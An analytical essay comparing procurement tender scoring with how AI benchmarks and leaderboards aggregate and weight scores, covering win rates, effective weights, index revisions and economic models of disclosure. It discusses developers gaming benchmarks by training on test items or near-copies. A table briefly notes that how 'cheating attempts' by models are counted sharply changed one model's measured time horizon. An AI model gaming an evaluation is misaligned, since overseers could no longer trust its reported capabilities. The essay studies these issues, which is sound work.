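They calculated the minimum number of tasks for each model in turn. One set of results was HELM's scores for 22 models on MMLU. The other was the Open LLM Leaderboard's scores for 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The medians were:

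| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | Can a newcomer swap two other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 | No |
| Median | 12 | 23 | No |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 | No, but there may be no ranking |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 | Yes |

Win rates hold up so well because they limit what any one task can contribute, whereas an average rewards a huge jump on a few tasks. In an invented case with similar proportions, a model scores 60% on each of 24 tasks and the leader scores 70%. The leader is ahead by 240 points, and each perfect score gains the model 40, so six perfect scores close the gap. If instead we compare win rates, and on each task the leader beats 99% of a very large field while the model beats 80%, the gaps add up to 24 × 0.19, or 4.56. A perfect score then gains the model only 0.20, because it can't beat more than 100% of its rivals, so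 it needs 23 perfect scores to catch up.

Finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection, since Gordienko and colleagues found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

The medians describe a typical model, which starts well short of first place. The advantage of win rates is less clear for models near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five or fewer tasks was enough for 0.98% of models to take first place when ranked by the mean, 0.49% by mean win rate and 0.33% by pairwise majority. On MMLU, five or fewer subjects were enough for three of the 22 models when ranked by the mean and for one by mean win rate, which must be the existing leader, since it needs no training.

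The number of tasks is also a doubtful measure of effort. MMLU's 57 subjects come in one public dataset, so a developer willing to train on 16 of them can train on all 57 with little extra effort. The extra tasks are a real obstacle only if different people protect them separately, or if training on more of them makes detection more likely.

### The price of an absolute score

The bribery model assumes a fixed set of competing models, so it leaves out the easiest way to manipulate a win rate, which is to add models. In the small example, adding two weaker models moved B ahead of A without any further training. Of the four rules, mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate by training on the test, but it is also the only one under which adding models can reverse the order of the leaders.

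Absolute scoring, which is preferred in procurement, therefore has an added drawback in AI evaluation. A supplier can't memorise a tender, so a buyer who drops a relative formula loses only the market information in the other bids. An evaluator who replaces win rates with averages, as HELM did, stops newcomers from reordering the leaders but makes it easier to reach the top by training on a few tasks. Averages seem better when the test items are secret, or when many entries are variants of the same few models. The case for win rates is stronger when the items are public and the set of models is small and stable.

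An evaluator could try to get both benefits by calculating win rates against a fixed, published panel of older models. Adding a model outside the panel wouldn't change any other model's score, and no task could contribute more than a full set of wins. Gordienko and colleagues didn't test such a rule, and it would stop separating the leaders once they all beat the whole panel. The choice of panel matters as much as a buyer's choice of reference price, because an evaluator who picks the panel after seeing the scores can make either A or B win. Against a panel of C and D, B scores 1.00 and A scores 0.67. Against two models that fall between A and B on the first two tasks and below both on the third, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.33.

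## Why do stated weights often misdescribe what a score rewards?

A criterion's stated weight sets the most points it can contribute, but the ranking depends on how many points separate the competitors. The criterion's influence on the ranking, called its effective weight, therefore depends on the spread of the scores as well as on the stated weight. If a buyer puts 60% of the weight on delivery time, price can still matter more when the delivery scores are close together and the price scores are far apart. Stated and effective weights can differ by a factor of ten.

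### A weight without a scale

The first theorem of Telgen and Schotanus is that weights play no role when a buyer compares total scores. Taken literally, this is false, since a buyer who keeps the formulas fixed and raises one weight can change the winner. What the theorem gets right is that a weight only multiplies the slope of its formula, so a buyer who hasn't published the slope can cancel out any weight. (The printed proof deletes the weights from both sides of an inequality, which is valid only if the slopes absorb them.)

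Suppose the buyer in the three-bid tender marks price and delivery out of 100 before applying the weights. In euros, a week saved is then worth:

value of a week = (delivery weight × marks per week) / (price weight × marks per euro)

If each week costs one delivery mark, the buyer can get these results:

| Weights (price / delivery) | Price scale | Value of a week | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | One mark off per €200 | €300 | Supplier 3 |
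| 60 / 40 | One mark off per €450 | €300 | Supplier 3 |
| 40 / 60 | One mark off per €50 | €75 | Supplier 1 |

Swapping the weights in the second row changes nothing, because the new price scale offsets the swap. In the third row, delivery still has a 60% weight, but the slowest supplier wins.

This makes the rule in *TNS Dimarso* hard to apply. The Court said that an evaluation method must not alter the published weights, but a judge can only tell whether it has by comparing it with some normal scale, which the weights don't supply. A buyer can supply one by publishing, for each criterion, the range over which marks run from 0 to 100. If price then has a weight of 40 and delivery time a weight of 60, going from the worst to the best price in the range is worth two thirds as much as going from the worst to the best delivery time.

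### Thresholds and bunched marks

Rejecting low-quality bids can make price more important than the buyer intended. About half of the Dutch tenders that Schotanus and colleagues tested for rank reversal had a minimum quality mark, usually 6 out of 10. With that minimum, the remaining bids can differ by at most 4 marks on quality instead of 10, while price keeps its full scale. Price therefore counts 2.5 times as much relative to quality as it would without the minimum. If the stated weights are 50/50, quality can separate two remaining bids by at most 20 points and price by up to 50, so the balance is closer to 71/29 in favour of price.

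The factor of 2.5 is an upper estimate because it assumes that quality marks would otherwise have spanned the whole scale. Marks in the Dutch data averaged 7.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8, so very low marks were already rare. If marks follow a bell curve with those values, cutting off everything below 6 reduces the standard deviation to about 1.0, and price counts roughly 1.7 times as much relative to quality. A buyer can correct for this by stretching the scale so that a mark of 6 earns no quality points and a 10 earns them all.

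Price can also decide a tender because the committee gives every bid nearly the same quality mark. Stilger and colleagues took real tenders with two bids each and calculated the tipping point, which is the price weight above which the cheaper, worse bid wins. The table compares the common curved formula with one that gives full marks to the cheapest bid and none to the most expensive:

| Quality of the two bids | Extra price of the better bid | Tipping point, curved | Tipping point, cheapest-to-dearest |
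|---|---|---|---|
| 37.8% and 38.2% | 1.4% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| 94.4% and 96.9% | 6.4% | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 28.6% and 75.4% | 4.1% | 92.3% | 31.9% |

In the first tender, the cheaper bid would win under the curved formula even if the buyer put 80% of the weight on quality. That seems reasonable, as the two bids hardly differ in quality. The result of the last tender under the cheapest-to-dearest formula is harder to defend. One bid has more than two and a half times the quality of the other and costs only 4% more, yet it loses once price carries a third of the weight.

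With only two bids, the cheapest-to-dearest formula always gives the cheaper one all the price points and the other none, whether their prices differ by one euro or a million. The law firm BTO (2016) describes a French tender with 60 points for quality and 40 for price in which this happened. The appeal court in Paris rejected the buyer's argument that the anomaly arose only because there were two bidders. It ruled the formula irregular because it ignored the real difference in price, and ordered the buyer to compensate the losing bidder.

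### The middle bid and the free bid

Many buyers score price with the curved formula and quality on a fixed scale. Denfield, in *Goldilocks and the three problems*, shows what this combination does to a bid of medium price and medium quality. The weights are 50/50:

| Bidder | Quality mark | Price | Quality points | Price points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | £50 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
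| B | 75 | £75 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 70.8 |
| C | 100 | £100 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 75.0 |

From each bid in the table to the next most expensive, quality rises by 25 marks and the price by £25. Each rise in quality adds 12.5 points, but the first rise in price loses 16.7 points and the second only 8.3. The middle bid therefore comes last, although it is exactly halfway between the other two on both quality and price.

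Denfield blames the mixture of a relative formula for price with an absolute one for quality, but the more exact cause is the curve in the price formula. Under the linear relative formula from the earlier tenders, the three bids would score 75, 62.5 and 50, with B in the middle. If the buyer instead awards half a point for each pound below a fixed maximum price of £100, all three bids score 50. That would suit a buyer who thinks one quality mark is worth £1.

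A very low price distorts the result more. BTO describes a tender that put 75% on quality and 25% on price, with a maximum price of £75 per unit. One bidder offered a price of £0. The curved formula divides the lowest price by each bid's price, so both rivals got no points for price, and the buyer gave the free bid all 25. The free bid beat its rivals by 16.46 and 23.13 points, although it had the lowest quality score.

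The margins imply quality scores of about 47, 49 and 56 out of 75. Quality scores therefore spanned less than 9 points, while price scores spanned 25. Measured by spread, price carried about three quarters of the weight and quality one quarter, the reverse of what the buyer had announced.

BTO calls the result absurd, but the winning bid was free, £65 per unit cheaper than the runner-up. It would still have won, by about 13 points, on a fixed scale that gave 25 points to a free bid and none to a bid of £75. A runner-up price of £1 would show the formula's fault more clearly. The runner-up would still have received no price points and lost by 16, whereas on the fixed scale it would have won by about 8.

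### Three points against thirty

Bunched scores cause the same problem in an AI index that averages several benchmarks. Suppose the leading models span 3 points on a nearly solved benchmark and 30 on a hard one. If each benchmark carries half the weight, the first can move a model's average by up to 1.5 points and the second by up to 15, so the hard benchmark can have ten times the effect despite the equal weights.

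Real gaps can be wider. According to Epoch AI, three leading models from the summer of 2025 scored between 85% and 87% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and between 41% and 67% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles. Averaging the two tests equally would have given the puzzles thirteen times as much influence on these models' ranking.

When every model scores close to the ceiling on a test, the remaining differences may come from luck or errors in the answer key, and they should have little influence on the overall score. But telling readers that the two tests count equally is still misleading.

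An evaluator can even out the spreads by rescaling each benchmark so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − worst) / (best − worst)

This is the cheapest-to-dearest price formula again, and it makes each model's score depend on which others took part. In this invented example, models P, Q and R span 3 points on an old test and 30 on a new one, and then a weak model, S, joins:

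| Model | Old test | New test | Plain average | Rescaled, without S | Rescaled, with S | Fixed reference points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 92 | 40 | 66.0 | **80.0** | 80.0 | **70** |
| Q | 90 | 52 | **71.0** | 66.7 | **97.0** | 62 |
| R | 89 | 22 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 45.5 | 22 |
| S | 59 | 22 | 40.5 | – | 0.0 | 12 |

Rescaling puts P ahead of Q because it gives the old test as much influence as the new one. When S scores 59 on the old test, that test's range widens from 3 points to 33. The other three models' rescaled scores then bunch near the top, so the old test has little influence on their ranking and Q returns to first place.

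The last column uses reference points that the evaluator chooses in advance: 88 and 93 on the old test, and 10 and 60 on the new one. Scores below the range count as 0. The tests then have equal influence on P, Q and R, and S can't change their order. The choice still matters, since ranges of 80 to 95 and 20 to 60 would put Q first. The reference points also go out of date, because better models will pass 93 and bunch at the top.

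Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses fixed reference values to score one part of its Intelligence Index. That part, AA-Briefcase, tests office work and gives each model an Elo-type rating, which depends on the other models. The company subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It freezes this result when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change what AA-Briefcase contributes to an earlier model's score. The company says it may update the reference values as models improve.

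### An index that changed its parts

Artificial Analysis has revised the whole index several times in 2026, and models that had not changed moved a long way:

| Revision | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| January (v3.0 to v4.0) | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 |
| June (v4.0 to v4.1) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 |
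| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 |
| October (v4.3 to v5) | GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| | GLM-5.3 | 44 | 32 |

In January the company replaced three older tests, including a mathematics competition, with three harder ones. Aigazine had reported the old scores, and The Decoder reported the new ones, in which Claude Opus 4.5 had overtaken Gemini 3 Pro. When every leading model gets nearly full marks on a test, removing it lowers all their scores by about the same amount and barely changes their order. The change in order therefore came mostly from the new tests and the new weights.

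In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. IFBench had kept its stated weight until then, but its effective weight among those models had shrunk. The company also introduced harder versions of other tests and shifted weight towards multi-step tasks. Compared with the old scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 11 points while Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro overtook MiMo-V2.5-Pro. An August update that mainly upgraded the AI graders had much less effect, and Artificial Analysis reported that the rankings stayed largely the same.

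The October revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index added two tests, upgraded three, removed three others and weighted four categories at 25% each. In September, Artificial Analysis had put GPT-6 Astra 9 points ahead of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Under the new version, the lead was 25 points, based on the scores in Artificial Analysis (2026) and *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026).

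The new version also raised the share of the index based on private questions or answers to 60%. GLM-5.3 may have fallen because its earlier scores benefited from public test questions, or because the new tests reward skills in which it was always weaker. Readers can't tell which from the totals, because the company changed the tests and their weights together. Publishing the old models' scores with one change at a time would separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new tests, but it wouldn't show which of the two explanations accounts for a low score on a new test.

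Readers also learn little from the stated weights about why one model in the index leads another. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, carries 15% of the weight, as much as any other test. According to 杨, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it and Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7%. That difference gives DeepSeek an advantage of about a third of an index point. Gemini still leads by 18 points overall, so its whole lead comes from the other tests.

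### Trying the formula out first

Chen and Smith, cited by Stilger and colleagues, advise buyers to simulate a formula's possible outcomes before using it. The buyer invents plausible bids, decides which one ought to win, and checks whether the formula selects it. Given the faults described above, useful test cases would include a bid of zero, a bid halfway between two others, a tender with only two bidders, and a set of bids with almost equal quality marks. The buyer in BTO's tender admitted that it hadn't expected a bid of zero, and testing one in a spreadsheet would have shown how it could affect the scores.

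The simulation should also calculate exchange rates, meaning how much of one criterion makes up for how much of another. Stilger and colleagues do this for a simplified purchase of office printers, where price counts for 70% and is scored with the curved formula, and three equally weighted quality features share the other 30%. If the cheapest bid costs €180,000 and has none of the features, a supplier can charge €30,000 more for the first feature it adds, another €42,000 for the second and another €63,000 for the third, and still tie with the cheapest bid. The notice would give the features equal weight, but the amount a supplier can charge for each depends on how many others it offers. Stilger and colleagues prefer formulas with a constant exchange rate, and think a buyer who uses any other kind should at least warn the suppliers.

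An AI evaluator can run the same check on invented score profiles, or on models too old to compete. Using the current leaders is riskier because their scores on many benchmarks are already public. An evaluator who adjusts the weights until the simulated ranking looks right may be choosing the winner. A buyer who tests a formula on last year's bids from the same suppliers runs a similar risk.

Some buyers would rather not publish what each point costs. Denfield notes that a fixed maximum price reveals this, and that some authorities may find it politically difficult to put a price on sensitive public services. But the scoring formula sets that price even if the buyer never states it.

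The Intelligence Index also has exchange rates, which readers can calculate from its published method. One percentage point on FrontierCode is worth 20 rating points on AA-Briefcase. The index gives 10% to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucination, which means declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore offsets a two-point rise in the hallucination rate. A hospital choosing a model to answer patients' questions might want a very different exchange rate.

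## Does announcing the scoring rule improve the work or only the score?

A published scoring rule restrains the buyer, but it also shows suppliers what to aim for. Telgen and Schotanus think this helps the buyer too. Their fourth theorem is that a buyer does best to disclose every detail of the scoring, because suppliers who know the rule write better bids.

Before it bids, a supplier can choose to pay for overtime and deliver sooner at a higher price, for instance, or to charge more and offer a longer guarantee. Several of these bids may bring the same profit, and a supplier who knows the rule will submit whichever scores highest. Suppose a supplier in the small tender would earn as much from delivering in 15 weeks for €4,500 as from delivering in 12 weeks for €4,800. The faster bid adds €100 to the price for each week saved. It scores higher if the formula makes a week worth €120, and lower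 if the formula makes it worth €75. A supplier who hasn't seen the formula has to guess which bid will score higher. A supplier who faces a relative formula has to guess too, which is why Telgen and Schotanus conclude that a buyer can fully disclose only an absolute one.

The last step of the proof assumes that the highest-scoring bid is the best bid for the buyer, which is true only if points match what the buyer wants. Under the absolute linear formula in the small tender, delivering a week sooner earns as many points as cutting the price by €500. Suppose a week is worth only €120 to the buyer, and a supplier can deliver three weeks sooner by adding €900 to its price. A supplier who knows the formula will do so, because it loses 1.8 points on price and gains 3 on delivery. The score rises by 1.2 points, and the buyer pays €900 for something worth €360. If the buyer had kept the formula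 secret, the supplier might have made a more sensible guess about what a week was worth.

A supplier can also raise its score without offering anything of value, for example by promising delivery in 12 weeks and taking 15. An AI developer can do the same by training on the benchmark's test data, which Gordienko and colleagues model as bribery.

The proof has another gap, unrelated to gaming. It compares bids that earn the supplier the same profit, but the scoring rule also affects how much profit suppliers can make.

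### Why a buyer might undervalue quality on purpose

Yeon-Koo Che analysed this problem in *Design Competition through Multi-Dimensional Auctions* (1993). In his model, a buyer values quality q at V(q) and pays a price p, so it gains V(q) − p. Each supplier privately knows its cost type, θ, and quality costs more for suppliers with a higher θ. The buyer announces a scoring rule, s(q) − p, where s may differ from V. Suppliers then bid a quality and a price, and the highest score wins.

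A supplier can choose its quality before it thinks about its rivals. If it wants a total score of S, it can charge s(q) − S, which gives it:

profit = s(q) − S − cost of q

Whatever S is, the best quality is the one with the largest gap between s(q) and its cost. Competition then affects only the price.

Suppose V(q) = 2√q, quality costs a supplier θq, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. If the buyer announces its true preferences, a supplier picks the q that maximises 2√q − θq, which is 1/θ². That quality maximises the combined gain of the buyer and the supplier, but the buyer doesn't get all of it. A supplier with θ = 1 can offer a score of up to 1 without making a loss, while a rival with θ = 1.5 can offer only 0.67. The cheaper supplier only needs to beat its rival, so it can keep up to 0.33 as profit.

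The buyer can cut this profit by rewarding quality less. The cheaper supplier saves money on every unit of quality, so its advantage shrinks when the rule calls for fewer units. Che's solution counts this effect as a cost. When the buyer asks a supplier of type θ for another unit of quality, all the cheaper types can keep more profit. In this example that adds θ − 1 to the cost of the unit, which brings it to 2θ − 1. The buyer therefore wants the quality that maximises 2√q − (2θ − 1)q, which is 1/(2θ − 1)². Suppliers will choose it if the buyer announces:

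s(q) = √q + q/2

| Supplier's cost type θ | Quality if the buyer announces V | Quality under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Every supplier offers lower quality than before, except one with the lowest possible costs. With two suppliers, the buyer's average gain still rises, from 0.614 to 0.648, while the suppliers' average profit falls from 0.159 to 0.099. The combined total of the buyer's gain and the suppliers' profit falls slightly.

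The buyer benefits from announcing a scoring rule only if suppliers believe it will keep to the rule. For a supplier with a θ of 1.5, raising quality from 0.25 to 0.44 costs 0.29. The improvement is worth 0.33 to the buyer but adds only 0.26 to the score, so the supplier doesn't offer it under the announced rule. Yet if a supplier did offer it and charged the extra 0.29, the buyer would prefer that bid. Suppliers who expect the buyer to follow its true preferences will write their bids for V and ignore s, so a buyer who cannot commit gains nothing by announcing s. Public buyers can commit more credibly than many private ones, because a losing bidder can sue if the buyer departs from the published criteria.

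Little of this carries over to AI benchmarks. Suppliers don't game the scoring rule in Che's model, since each delivers the quality it bids. The buyer undervalues quality only because it pays the price and wants to pay less. A benchmark evaluator doesn't pay developers for their points, so it has no such reason to give a capability less weight than it deserves. A ministry buying an AI system through a scored tender would have that reason. Che's point about commitment applies more widely, because developers won't work towards an announced rule if they expect the evaluator to change it once the results are in.

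### How much weight should a benchmark item get?

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model (1991) describes an employer that can measure some parts of a job better than others. If the employer pays generously for the parts it can measure, the worker neglects the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test results, for example, may spend more time on test practice and less on the rest of their job.

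Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply this model to benchmarks. Their designer announces a weight for each item in a test, and a developer, which they call a lab, decides where to put its effort. With one item and one kind of effort, the developer chooses effort a, the item score is A × a plus noise with variance s, and the effort costs ½ × C × a². If the item has weight v, the developer maximises:

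v × A × a − ½ × C × a² − ½ × r × s × v²

The last term is the cost of risk. A training run can turn out badly however much work went into it, and r measures how much the developer minds. The best level of effort is v × A / C, which gives an expected item score of v × x, where x = A² / C. Haupt and colleagues call x the item's improvability. If each point is worth w to society, the designer should maximise that value minus the costs of effort and risk:

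w × x × v − ½ × x × v² − ½ × r × s × v²

Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives the best weight:

v* = xw / (x + rs)

If w, x and r all equal 1, an item without noise should get a weight equal to its full value of 1, an item with noise of 0.25 should get 0.8, and an item with noise of 1 should get 0.5. If the designer gave that last item a weight of 1, effort and risk would each subtract 0.5, leaving no net benefit.

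The same steps work for many items and many kinds of effort. The weights v and values w become lists, A becomes a table of how each activity affects each item, C holds the costs, and Σ holds the noise. Improvability becomes the matrix M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ, in which the entry for two items is large if the same work improves both. The developer's best effort is C⁻¹Aᵀv and the expected scores are Mv, so the designer maximises:

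wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r vᵀΣv

The derivative is zero when (M + rΣ)v = Mw, which gives:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

In the matrix version, the best weights can favor a worthless item. Suppose the same training improves two items equally. The first is worth 1 to society and has noise of 1, while the second is worth nothing but has noise of only 0.25. If r is 1, the best weights are 0.17 for the valuable item and 0.67 for the worthless one, because the worthless item measures the training more precisely. But if the developer can also do something, at the same cost, that improves only the worthless item, the best weights change to 0.36 and 0.29. A designer therefore has to know what developers could do to raise each item, as well as what the item is worth.

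### An audit of real test items

Haupt and colleagues used the model to audit OLMES, a collection of older multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU. They estimated the three ingredients separately:

- **Value:** They used a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they would like AI to take over and where they want to keep people involved. An AI model matched test items to kinds of work.
- **Improvability:** They compared versions of a small model that had received different amounts of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and reinforcement learning, and put a price on each.
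- **Noise:** They measured how much item scores varied when developers trained the same small model eight times from different random starting points.

Few items tested work that people wanted AI to help with. Only 6% of the matches fell on activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance, and more than a quarter fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. Each of the 52 maths items in the comparison fit the workers' preferences less well than at least one general-knowledge item. That ranking depends on whose preferences count, and Haupt and colleagues say they left out those of consumers, students and scientists, among others.

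Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve half of the items, while reinforcement learning was cheapest for about a third and pretraining for only 14%. The pretraining items typically cost 29 times as much to improve as the fine-tuning items. A benchmark that weights all items equally would therefore encourage developers to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix. Noise also varied widely. After adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, had about three times as much noise as MMLU.

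The audit doesn't test the formula, because Haupt and colleagues never combine the three estimates into a set of weights. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 4 billion parameters for the cost estimates and 410 million for noise.

All the fine-tuning data in the audit came from collections of maths problems, yet fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on an MMLU question about theories of public relations, at $385 for a 10% gain. A model is unlikely to learn about public relations from maths problems, so it may instead have become better at answering test questions. Under the theory, that would count as a full gain for society, which raises a doubt about the whole approach.

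### Effort that raises only the score

The theory in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* doesn't account for gaming. It measures society's benefit by expected item scores, so any effort that raises the score of a valuable item counts as valuable. In this model, a developer can waste effort on worthless items but can't fake an improvement on a valuable one. The appendices don't change this. One allows for more complicated costs and responses to effort, and another adds a second developer, but both still count higher expected scores as a benefit.

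It isn't hard to add gaming to the one-item version. Suppose the developer can also train on near-copies of the item, which raises the score but is worth nothing to society. Let z be the improvability of the item through this second activity, defined in the same way as x, with separate costs. The designer now also has to subtract ½ × z × v² for the wasted effort, and the best weight becomes:

v* = xw / (x + z + rs)

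Gaming lowers the best weight in the same way as noise. With w, x, r and z all equal to 1 and noise of 0.25, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Without gaming, the item has a net social benefit of 0.40. If gaming is possible and the designer ignores it by keeping the weight at 0.8, the benefit drops to 0.08. Lowering the weight to 0.44 raises the benefit only to 0.22. Keeping the test items secret would reduce z, and the designer could still announce the weights.

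Telgen and Schotanus's theorem applies best when z is close to zero. In that case, if the weights are right, suppliers who know them have little choice but to do better work. When z is large, developers mainly learn from a high announced weight what is worth faking.

### Evidence from auctions

Laboratory auctions with scoring rules provide less evidence about disclosure than they might seem to. In *A Comparison of Buyer-Determined and Price-Based Multiattribute Mechanisms*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Haruvy and Katok (2007) compared a buyer who commits to the lowest price with one who may choose any bid. In practice, a buyer with a free choice often doesn't disclose its reasons, but in the experiment the bidders knew that this buyer would always take the bid with the highest quality minus price. The comparison therefore tests the effect of commitment rather than secrecy.

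The computer gave each of the 160 participants a cost and a quality, and they bid only on price. The table shows the buyer's average gain when the bidders had already practised in 200 rounds against a computer:

| Bidders | Correlation between cost and quality | Lowest price wins | Highest quality minus price wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.72 | 28 | 46 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 132 | 123 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 131 | 196 |

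In the middle row, the buyer does better by promising to ignore quality, because good suppliers charge more when they know quality counts. This is a more extreme version of Che's advice. In theory, a supplier with a cost of 50 and a quality of 200 who faces one rival should bid 75 if the lowest price wins and 125 if quality counts. With four bidders, competition keeps prices down even when quality counts, and a buyer who ignores quality gets the best supplier in only a fifth of the auctions.

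The participants couldn't change their quality. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and colleagues point out that if only price counted, suppliers who could choose their quality would offer the lowest allowed. AI developers do choose what to improve, so leaving a capability out of a benchmark to save money would probably lead them to improve it less.

In *Scoring Rules in Experimental Procurement*, Albano, Cipollone and colleagues also told every bidder the rule, and they varied the weights. Their bidders were 90 students at LUISS, a university in Rome, who bid in groups of five, each with a quality that the computer had assigned. The most efficient bidder won 95% of the auctions when price carried one third of the weight, but only 43% when it carried two thirds.

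Part of the explanation is that the heavier price weight brings the bidders' possible scores closer together. High quality was expensive, so a good bidder lost on price much of what it gained on quality. With a two-thirds weight on price, bidders with qualities of 0.3 and 0.4 could score at most 0.555 and 0.553, so a slight misjudgement by either could decide the auction. The experiment defines the most efficient bidder as the one with the highest possible score under the rule in force. It can therefore show whether the rule picks that bidder, but not whether that bidder is the best one for the buyer.

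Real tenders offer more direct evidence. Albano, Dini and Zampino (2008), in *Suppliers' Behavior in Competitive Tendering*, studied IT contracts that Italy's procurement agency awarded for the Ministry of Economy and Finance. They found that the scoring rule influenced the ratio of price to quality in the bids much more than the suppliers' past experience did. Telgen and Schotanus cite the study in support of their theorem because absolute formulas led to better ratios than relative ones. This is consistent with the idea that suppliers bid better when they can calculate their own points. But the formulas were not assigned at random, so the contracts with absolute formulas may have differed in other ways.

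*Bidding for Complex Projects* (Albano, Dini and Zampino, 2009) offers less support for the theorem. Quality depended mainly on the supplier's experience, while the scoring rule and the expected competition had more effect on price. High quality also tended to come with low prices, so suppliers weren't simply trading one for the other, as the formula gave them reason to.

The theorem also assumes that suppliers can find their best bid once they know the rule. In *Bidding on price and quality* (2023), Camboni, Corazzini and colleagues had sellers compete in a laboratory under scoring rules that combined price and quality. Both efficiency and the buyer's benefit fell short of the theoretical prediction. But in *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2005), Engelbrecht-Wiggans and colleagues report an experiment in which letting bidders offer combinations of price, quality and delivery time raised both efficiency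 and the buyer's welfare. A large AI developer can test thousands of variants of a model before submitting one, so it should find it easier to exploit a known rule than a student in a laboratory does.

None of these studies compared the same tender with the rule announced and with it hidden. The claim that disclosure improves the work therefore rests mostly on theory, with some indirect support from the Italian tenders.

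### Developers who compete on the same benchmark

A developer's reward usually depends on its rivals' scores as well as its own. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several capabilities. The leaderboard has fixed weights, and each developer maximises its weighted chance of beating the others, minus what it spends.

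In the theory, whether a common target makes models alike depends on the developers' strengths and on the weights. Developers who turn investment into ability in similar ways can end up with similar models. But if two capabilities carry the same weight, and each of two developers is four times as productive as the other in one of them, each can do best by investing only in its own strength. In another example, though, a capability with 65% of the weight attracts nearly all the effort of two developers with quite different methods, and they end up with almost the same profile.

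If a tiny lead is enough to win, there may be no stable outcome. When two developers are level, each can gain by investing a little more. When one is ahead, the other does best to overtake it or give up, and the leader then wants to change its own investment. Raman and colleagues prove that in a simple version of this contest, for any pair of fixed investments, at least one developer could gain by changing its own.

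In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues model a contest between two developers in which the higher score wins a prize. The formula for the best weights has the same form as before, but r is replaced by a number that can be negative. When it is negative, the designer should give noisy items more weight instead of less. This happens when the prize is so large that both developers spend too much on winning it. Noise then helps because it weakens the link between spending and success.

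In both of these models, every investment builds something that counts as real ability. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) separates investment from real ability. It describes a leader–follower game in which the benchmark's designer moves first and developers respond through post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training. Raman and colleagues describe the paper's central question as whether the resulting ranking still reflects the AI models' underlying quality.

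Tuning to an announced scoring rule can change which model ranks first if it costs one developer less than another. Suppose model A deserves 70 points and model B 67, and both developers can pay for tuning that raises the score without adding real ability. If tuning costs them the same and adds 5 points to each score, A still leads by 75 to 72, so the scores are too high but the ranking is right. If B's developer can tune at a third of the cost, it will add three times as many points, say 6 against 2, and B leads by 73 to 72. A designer who sets the rule before developers respond could try to prevent this by choosing tests on which tuning gains little or costs everyone about the same.

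According to Raman and colleagues, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show that rewarding developers by ordinary win rate can encourage them to build similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

Raman and colleagues also looked for these patterns in the ratings of 422 models on LMArena from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. For every extra 10 points by which a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next leading model gained about 4.8 points more in that category. The gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. But in 29 of 104 developer-category combinations, the developer stayed either above or below its expected rating in every quarter.

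The ratings alone don't show whether developers improved their models or learned what LMArena's voters like, and Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused the changes. They compare the ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of LMArena's leader handled 70% of the text there, which suggests that the ratings track something users want, unless many of those users chose their models from the leaderboard.

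## Which parts of a test should stay sealed, and how many attempts should be allowed?

If a tender notice values a week of delivery time at €120, suppliers can use that figure to decide what to offer, and a supplier who promises faster delivery to score higher has to deliver sooner. A developer who sees a test question in advance, however, can raise its model's score by training the model on the answer, even if the model learns nothing else. The economic models in which suppliers write better bids once they know the scoring rule therefore support publishing an AI evaluation's rules, but not its questions.

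### What to announce and what to seal

| Part of the evaluation | Before the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, with a few sample items | Announce | Developers can work on the ability itself |
| Weights, metric, number of tries, aggregation rule | Announce | The evaluator can't choose them to suit a result |
| How failed, interrupted and cheating attempts count | Announce | This choice moved GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from 11 hours to more than 270 |
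| Test items | Seal | A model can memorise them |
| Answers and grading code | Seal | A model can copy them |

In a marking rubric for open-ended answers, the general standard, such as "a correct diagnosis earns half the marks", belongs with the published rules. The marking points for a particular question usually give away its answer, so they belong with the sealed items.

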